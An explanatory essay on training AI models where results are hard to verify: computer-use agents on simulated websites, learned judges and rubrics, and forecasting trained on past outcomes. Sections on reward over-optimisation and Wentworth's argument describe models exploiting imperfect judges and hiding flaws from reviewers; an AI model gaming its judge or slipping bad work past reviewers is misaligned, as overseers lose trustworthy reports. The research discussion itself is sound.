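Computer use, in which a model reads a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, is a test of how much repeatability matters. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models had improved at it much more slowly than at programming, even though anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item. He attributed much of the delay to a lack of what he calls "grindability". A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a code base, but if they all try the same checkout on Amazon, the company will detect and block them.

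Patel concedes there are other explanations. Pretraining data includes much less high-quality visual material than text, and video quickly fills the context window, which limits how much a model can process at once.

*Fara-1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), supports his account of the obstacles. They report that live websites limited the training data they could collect for their computer-use models. Tasks expire as dates pass and pages change, some sites restrict bots, and many tasks need a login or end in an irreversible action, such as a purchase.

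However, the project also casts doubt on Patel's premise that computer use is easy to verify. A training program cannot check a shop's internal database to see whether an order went through correctly. Awadallah and colleagues had to use language models to judge each attempt from screenshots and other records, and such judges make mistakes. Attempts on a live website are therefore hard to verify as well as hard to repeat. A copy of the site solves both problems, so if training on copies succeeded, that would not show which problem had held models back.

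By May 2026, AI systems had become much better at using computers. OpenAI's Operator had scored 58.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. A system that Awadallah and colleagues built around GPT-5.4 scored 83.4%. On another set with less common types of tasks, the same system took the right intermediate steps in 79.6% of cases but reached the correct final result in only 57.4%.

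Microsoft's own models improved without practising each task thousands of times. They learned by imitating successful attempts by the GPT-5.4 system. About 60% of their training examples came from live websites and about 13% from copies. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for its slightly smaller predecessor, though the larger model also started from a newer base model. A model can therefore make rapid progress in a setting that is hard to repeat if it has a good teacher, but this does not explain how the teacher acquired the skill.

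The rival explanations also have some support. The developers added 170,000 examples that taught the models to locate buttons and other items on a screen, which suggests that ordinary pretraining had not taught this well enough. The limited context window was easier to work around. The models keep a written record of all their earlier thoughts and actions but only the three latest screenshots, which gave the best balance between success and the amount of input. Poor visual perception was probably not the whole problem, since GPT-5 scored only 57.7% when it received screenshots with the items on each page already labelled.

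### Building copies of websites and offices

To build a copy, Awadallah and colleagues first record people using the original application. A coding agent uses the recordings to write a specification, then builds the visible pages, the server behind them and a database. It fills the database with data about an invented person. The email application, for example, contains the inbox of an employee at a small technology firm, with consistent meetings, projects and colleagues. The first version usually has buttons that don't work and missing features, so people review it and the agent repairs it, typically over three to five rounds.

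The developers can compare the database row by row before and after each attempt, then reset it. If the task was to move a meeting to Thursday, the comparison should show one changed date and nothing else. A language model still makes the final judgment, but it has exact evidence, and its judgments are less noisy than those based on live websites.

The main cost of making a copy is the labour of recording and reviewing. Microsoft made only six copies, including a calendar, a marketplace and a media streaming service. Patel calls the process labour-intensive and estimates that AI laboratories spend billions of dollars on training environments of all kinds. Once a copy exists, the only cost of further attempts is computing. On live websites, Microsoft's earlier system produced checked examples for about $1 each. At that price, the 5.3 million answers that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have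 cost $5.3 million.

Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once AI can build accurate copies by itself. This already works for puzzles. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write small programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The model made eight attempts at each of about 100 topics, and the researchers kept the 418 programs that worked and whose difficulty they could control. Training on the puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard reasoning test from 65.9% to 75.2%. But a copy of an online shop has to match a shop that already exists, whereas a puzzle consists entirely of its rules, so the program that generates it leaves nothing out.

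### How well skills learned in copies hold up

Skills learned in copies of software seem to carry over well to the originals, at least on simple tasks. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) compared agents trained in synthetic applications with agents trained in the real ones, testing both in the real ones. The agents trained in synthetic applications did about 3% better, relative to a success rate of 40.9%. With about 149 test tasks, that is a difference of only two tasks, so the two kinds of training worked roughly equally well. Copies may therefore be useful mainly because they allow more attempts, rather than because agents learn more from each one.

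*MobileGym* (2026) describes a similar test with phones. After reinforcement learning on a simulated phone, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on a real phone was within 3.8 percentage points of its rate in the simulator. The test covered 59 tasks and left out 189 that the model had kept failing in the simulator. The researchers call it an existence proof. They checked every real-phone result by hand and found that a language model judge had scored about 10% of them wrongly, which illustrates how hard it is to verify attempts outside a simulator.

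A model trained in a faulty copy of a setting can learn the wrong lessons. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a method that used verified synthetic websites beat training on unverified ones by 6 to 17 percentage points on three outside tests. Some of the gain may have come from rewards that the method gave before the end of a task, and the outside tests also used artificial websites.

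Even a working copy leaves things out. *WebForge* (2026) points out that earlier test sites had no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays, and adds them. The processes behind the screen are harder to reproduce. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that an agent may fail on a live system that looks exactly like its simulation, because the simulation only approximates processes such as payment. For example, an agent that has never had a card declined for suspected fraud won't have learned how to respond.

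### People who cannot be simulated

In November 2026, Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that this gap will slow AI in most office work. He borrows the idea from robotics. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further changes. Learning to hammer a nail this way is much harder because a hammer shifts in the hand, while the floor stays still under a walking robot. A small error in the simulated forces can produce a technique that works only in the simulation.

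Lee compares programming and mathematics to walking, because a training environment can reproduce their rules exactly. Most office work is more like hammering, because it involves other people, whose reactions are almost impossible to simulate. For example, a lawyer has to persuade an opponent to settle, and an architect has to find out what a client really wants. Patel reaches a similar conclusion about starting a business or winning an election, where each attempt has to happen in the real world and may take years.

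Developers do simulate people in limited roles. In Microsoft's project, a language model plays the user, answering the agent's questions and making follow-up requests. This is probably good enough when the agent only needs a travel date or a seat preference. It is less convincing when success depends on whether a person becomes annoyed or loses trust. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cites a finding by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones in tests of agents.

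Lee's claim is too strong for some settings. Cicero, for example, learned to predict people accurately enough to do well at Diplomacy. But it had records of many human games played under the same rules, and few offices keep anything comparable.

METR's estimates of models' time horizons kept growing while laboratories trained the models in simulated environments. This growth counts against inferring from Ord's figures that learning must stall as tasks get longer. It is little evidence against Lee's argument, which would lead us to expect progress on METR's tasks because a computer can score all of them and the model works on them alone.

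The same limitation applies to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in fields such as engineering, social work and real estate. Lee himself reports that the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. But the model only receives a document and returns another. It doesn't have to call a client or settle a disagreement between colleagues.

A better test of Lee's argument would be to train an agent to handle complaints from simulated customers, then measure its improvement with both simulated and real customers. If the gains carried over to real customers as well as *MobileGym*'s carried over to a real phone, his argument would be much weaker.

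## Learned judges and rubrics in place of exact checks

No computer program can verify that medical advice is sound or that a short story is good. To train a model on such tasks, developers use a learned judge, a model trained to score answers. The judge returns a score within seconds, so training can run much as it does for mathematics. Whether the model improves depends on how closely the scores follow real quality, and on whether they still do after the model has trained on them for a while.

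### Reward models and language models as judges

Reward models, which learn to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, are one kind of learned judge. They turn the gap between two answers' scores, s_A and s_B, into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean that either answer is equally likely to be preferred. The formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A if its score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. After training, the reward model can score new answers without further human judgments. But training needs many comparisons, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

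Developers can avoid collecting comparisons by asking a general-purpose language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. The rating then depends on the model's own standard for a good answer. A rubric sets the standard in a written list of weighted criteria.

### Scoring a medical answer by hand

Gunjal and colleagues turn a rubric into a reward by taking the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

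reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. A rubric whose only criterion is matching the known answer gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

One question in their training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. In training, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common pitfalls 0.9. The table applies these weights to three invented answers.

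| Criterion | Weight | Safe dose with working | Safe dose alone | Full dose with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
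| Interprets the blood result as severe and needing caution | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | No | No |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 3.4/5.3 = 0.64 | 1.0/5.3 = 0.19 | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 |

The answer recommending five times the safe dose scores higher than the one giving the safe dose without explanation. If a training group contained only those two answers, GRPO would make the dangerous one more likely. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle in this way. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

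### How much rubrics help

For the main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o use reference answers to write rubrics for about 20,000 questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, and tested the trained model on HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the conversations, and a language model decides which criteria each answer meets.

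The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on the judge's ratings without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that particular judge rewards. In a parallel experiment with science questions, the gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers. This smaller gain is better evidence that the model learned something beyond what the judge rewards.

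A further experiment compared sources of feedback, training on part of HealthBench and testing on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| The judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| The judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
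| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the judge's plain rating, a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The rubric written without a reference contained no new medical knowledge from experts, so spelling out the criteria must have made the judge more useful. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, which suggests developers can save much of the experts' time.

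Average scores on HealthBench can hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their performance was about a third lower in the worst case. The models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

### A learned judge for software

Judges can also help where exact checks exist but are coarse or faulty, as unit tests often are. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge attempts at programming tasks without running any code. The model reads the full record of an attempt and answers "yes" or "no" as to whether it solved the task. The attempt's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

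The judge was good at picking the best of several attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of tasks with one attempt and 74.6% when the judge chose among 32 attempts.

Using a judge for training was harder. Shum and colleagues describe two early judges that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt. When they used the judges as rewards, one supported steady improvement and the other made training collapse. A judge can pick a winner by putting one good attempt at the top, but in training its scores for all the other attempts matter too. The failed judge often gave high scores to unsuccessful attempts and low scores to successful ones. It was also badly calibrated, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right.

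The table shows the results of training a model with four kinds of reward, tested on tasks outside SWE-bench Verified.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On these tests, the good judge was about as useful as running the code. On SWE-bench Verified itself, training with the judge alone improved results faster at first but ended with a lower score. Training with both the judge and the tests reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the combined reward, an attempt that passes the tests gets 1 plus the judge's score, while a finished attempt that fails gets only the judge's score. The judge's score therefore ranks attempts within each group but can't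 place a failed attempt above a passing one.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes similar results from other studies. In one, combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

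But SWE-RM still relied on exact checks for its training. Shum and colleagues labelled the examples by running tests, so the judge learned to predict test results. It also needed many examples. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 48 percentage points after training on 500 attempts, and about a seventh of that after 100,000. A programmer can run 100,000 tests in a short time, but nobody has records of 100,000 comparable corporate strategies and their outcomes, so a judge of strategy would have to learn from people's opinions.

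### When the score rises and quality falls

A model that trains against an imperfect judge can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the judge's score lowers true quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

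They measured how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour with d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true score followed a different curve for each method of optimisation:

- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the formula for choosing the best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers lowers the true score to about 0.95, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher than before.

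Gao and colleagues fitted the curve for this method to data with n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A penalty for departing from the original behaviour did not raise it in their experiments, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The main weakness of both studies is that they used another model's ratings in place of human judgement.

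Recent work has found the same problem with rubrics. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum. But when they used GPT-5.2 to compare the stories with the original model's, the trained model's win rate levelled off early, at around 55–65%. They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, while the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

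Their remedy uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of the others in its group that it beats. Training also begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with the newest always carrying half the total weight, so the target has changed by the time the model starts to exploit one criterion.

With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% after training on the fixed rubric. Training with pairwise comparisons but without gradually adding criteria gave 69.6%, so most of the gain over the fixed rubric came from the comparisons. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence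 that people noticed the improvement, but the annotators did not compare the new method with a fixed rubric.

The size of the improvement also depended on the judge. In direct comparisons on another writing test, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 preferred them 59.2% of the time. When Claude scored against a rubric instead, it gave the trained model's stories a slightly lower average score.

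In health advice, the method raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed general rubric and 13.5% for rubrics written for each question. Pairwise comparison contributed little here. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can reliably score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" on its own, while a criterion such as "has a clear plot" is easier to judge by comparison.

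A developer who sees only the judge's score cannot tell when quality has peaked, because the score keeps rising afterward. Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps by checking story quality separately with a stronger model. For a task whose real results take years to appear, that check would either be slow or rely on another judge's opinion. With a judge, developers therefore need slow feedback less often, but they still need some to know when to stop.

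### Expert opinion and later outcomes

A judge can quickly apply current expert opinion, but it can't supply an outcome that arrives later, which matters most when the experts are wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from children at high risk of allergy until the age of three. In 2015 a trial that followed 640 high-risk infants to the age of five found that eating peanuts from infancy cut peanut allergy by about 80%. A rubric that paediatricians wrote in 2000 would probably have rewarded advice to avoid peanuts. Even if a judge had applied that rubric perfectly, further training would have made the model give the wrong answer more consistently.

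Expert opinion includes what experts have learned from earlier outcomes. Decades of trials have taught doctors a great deal about which treatments work, and a rubric can pass that knowledge to a model without new trials. Judges should therefore be most useful in fields where experts have had good feedback, and least useful in fields where they have not, such as long-range business strategy.

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), shows how much a grader can miss. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's. They saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled work, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders may still have recognised some models by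 their style, and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

The graders could not see what happened when somebody used the work. An engineer grading a redesigned workplace layout, for example, can check the measurements and judge whether the plan looks sensible, but can't see whether people walk less or work faster. The graders also considered style and appearance, and Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best overall result, did particularly well on formatting and slide layout.

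In that result, graders rated the model's work as good as the professional's or better on 47.6% of tasks. Understanding AI reports a later rise to more than 85%. This rise shows that models can improve quickly at producing work that looks good to an expert, but it measures that improvement properly only if experts also graded the later work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the grader was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models.

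A win rate also counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work unfit for use about 29% of the time. This includes the roughly 3% of cases they rated catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Most of the other times, they rated the work either acceptable but weaker than the professional's, or better than it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

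Training with a judge assumes that recognising good work is easier than producing it. GDPval gives this some support, since professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, while graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. But the graders often disagreed, so the time saved came with a loss of reliability.

Review time also limits how much a better model can help. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time that an expert needs if she tries the model once and redoes the work when it falls short:

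expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

Here w is the probability that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so the total time was about 360 minutes, which saved only 11%. If w were 85%, the total would fall to about 174 minutes, and review would take more than 60% of it. Even with a perfect model, an expert who reviewed everything this carefully would work less than four times as fast as before.

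Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They defined a "generation-verification gap" as the average quality of the answer a model selects from N of its own attempts, minus the average quality of a single attempt. To measure it, they had a model write N stories and choose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, picked the chosen stories over single attempts more than half the time, even when N was 2. The gap grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

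The definition is weaker than its name suggests, since a model can have a gap even when its judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose half of a model's stories are good, and the model identifies the better story 60% of the time when it sees one good and one bad. Choosing between two stories then gives a good one in 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55% of cases, compared with 50% for a single attempt. The experiment therefore shows that a model's judgement contains useful information, which is enough for training to begin, but not that judging is easy.

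The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the general claim that checking is easier than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, for example, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Similarly, anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but recognising such a number without knowing its factors can be extremely hard.

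Critics reply that a reviewer doesn't need to judge every possible submission. If a program doesn't obviously stop, she can reject it and ask for a simpler one, or require a proof that it stops. If someone submits a number and says it has two prime factors, she can ask for the factors and quickly multiply them to check. On this view, only borderline or obscure cases are difficult, and the reviewer can refuse to accept them.

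Wentworth answers that refusing such cases is not enough when somebody is trying to get a bad submission past the reviewer. Software that looks simple may still contain a hidden security flaw. Because the attacker needs to hide only one flaw, the reviewer has to consider every place it could be. His critics point out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found, so a second AI system could search for flaws and show them to the reviewer. But confirming a particular flaw is much easier than confirming that none remain. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice when a reviewer had been fooled, so the scarcity of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

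Training against a judge creates this kind of pressure even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone, because training also reinforces mistakes that the judge overlooks. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured are what one would expect from Wentworth's argument.

The critics' best answer is to demand evidence that is easy to check. This works well in mathematics, where a model can supply a Lean proof with its theorem, but less well for a five-year business plan. A judge can check the reasons, sources and calculations the model supplies, but no evidence supplied with the plan can settle how customers and competitors will respond.

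## Training on past events whose outcomes are known

Customers have already responded to thousands of earlier business plans, and many of the results are on record. The same is true of elections, court cases and product launches. A developer can ask a model to forecast an event that is already over, as long as the model doesn't know how it ended, and score the forecast at once. Training on such events has four steps:

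1. Choose a date in the past, such as 1 March 2025, and a question that was open then, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June.
2. Give the model only information published before that date and have it write several forecasts, each ending in a probability.
3. Score each forecast against what happened.
4. Make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more probable, as in RLVR.

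The central bank took three months to decide, but the training program can look up the decision in a fraction of a second. Developers also use the first three steps alone to test a forecaster or a strategy, and they call this a backtest.

### The Brier score

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself, so training needs a score that rewards honest probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability of an event is q, the expected score is:

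q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the honest probability gives the lowest expected score. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

A forecaster with a good Brier score may have very little skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can do well when most questions have the same answer. If only 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

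Foreseeing rare events also improves the score only slightly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the others gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. Yet a government or an investor might care most about the rare events.

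### Gains from training on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The researchers gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 software-generated questions. They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

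| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| After training on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| After training on 110,000 questions, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the market. Some of the improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 may come from combining forecasts rather than from the extra questions.

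Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model makes one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast does better on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences the same size, so training favours the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

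In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain by training the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on only 5,120 questions. A separate language model read later news and decided what had happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this reward favours honesty, but it punishes confident mistakes more severely. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty for a 99.9% forecast is ten times the penalty for a 50% forecast, compared with four times under the Brier score.

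Training consisted of 160 updates, each using 32 questions. The forecasts were for events a few days to several weeks ahead. If each update had required a two-week wait for outcomes, training would have taken about six years.

After training, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated questions. A version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions without the training. But before training, the model was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. If 23% of the Metaculus events happened, a constant forecast of 23% would have scored 0.177, slightly better than the trained model, so part of the gain could come from learning how often such events happen. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which runs the platform that generated the training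 questions.

A model can reason badly about a yes-or-no question and still have a good chance of earning a reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) therefore uses open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. One language model wrote roughly 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another helped to filter them down to the 52,183 that make up the OpenForesight dataset.

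The choice of reward again changed what the model learned. The model gave an answer and its confidence q, and its adapted Brier reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, so it rarely got feedback on guesses at hard questions. Adding 1 to the reward for every correct answer raised the average for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

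After training mainly on OpenForesight, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on 302 questions from May to August 2025. It was less accurate than some of the larger models. In a separate experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, and the results kept improving as Chandak and colleagues added questions.

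### How AI forecasters compare with people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that the best AI systems were about as good as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test, takes some questions from prediction markets and others from databases that track things such as share prices and conflicts. As Epoch AI notes, the outcomes are unknown when the models answer, so the models can't have learned them in training.

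Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute needs a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models on newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Its earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that most of the questions with known outcomes had short horizons.

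The gap is also narrowing in live contests. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Entrants had to forecast only about four months ahead, and the humans among them weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches.

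Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters more directly with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier and far too small a lead to rule out chance. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot, so combining forecasts may account for part of the bot team's strength.

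AI forecasters are therefore close to the best people on questions that resolve within months, and it is too early to know how well they forecast years ahead. Training on past outcomes was probably not the main cause of their progress. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that most of the best systems had no special training in forecasting, and Hindustan Times attributes much of the later improvement to larger general-purpose models. But forecasting companies do use past outcomes to improve their systems, by changing a bot's instructions or sources, rerunning it on old questions and keeping the changes that help.

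### How the answer leaks into the test

A backtest is valid only if the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. Researchers call it leakage when information about the outcome reaches the model. This can happen through the model's training text, its search results or the choice of questions.

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training text, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date doesn't guarantee the model has seen nothing later. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it correctly dated a meeting to 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, because October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. The only safe limit is the model's release date.

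*Future-as-Label* didn't keep to that limit. It tested Qwen3 on forecasts dated from February 2025, but Chandak and colleagues note that the model has no published cutoff. They began their own test in May because Alibaba released Qwen3 in April. The model's poor score before forecasting training suggests that it had memorized few outcomes, though the training could still have taught it to use those it had partly memorized.

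Even a faint memory can distort the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull that moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the actual outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times as large, so its square falls by a share of:

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose that without leaked information, a model would have given a 60% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score improves to 0.04. The leak has then produced three-quarters of the false improvement that moving the forecast all the way to 100% would produce.

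Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of check to five leading models using only questions resolved after the models' cutoffs, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still appeared to have it because they did better on the earlier questions. A model can legitimately predict the weeks just after its cutoff better than the following year, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since the legitimate advantage should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. With these methods, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simpler check, although they could have missed small leaks.

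Search engines leak information about later events, even when limited to older pages, because they rank those pages using current knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Publishers also update old pages without changing the date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of live search, and they gave the model nothing from the month before an event.

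The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 was "no". A model given the date of the test can deduce this without any information about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced in this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which either answer would already be known. For their Polymarket test, Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose original closing date had passed.

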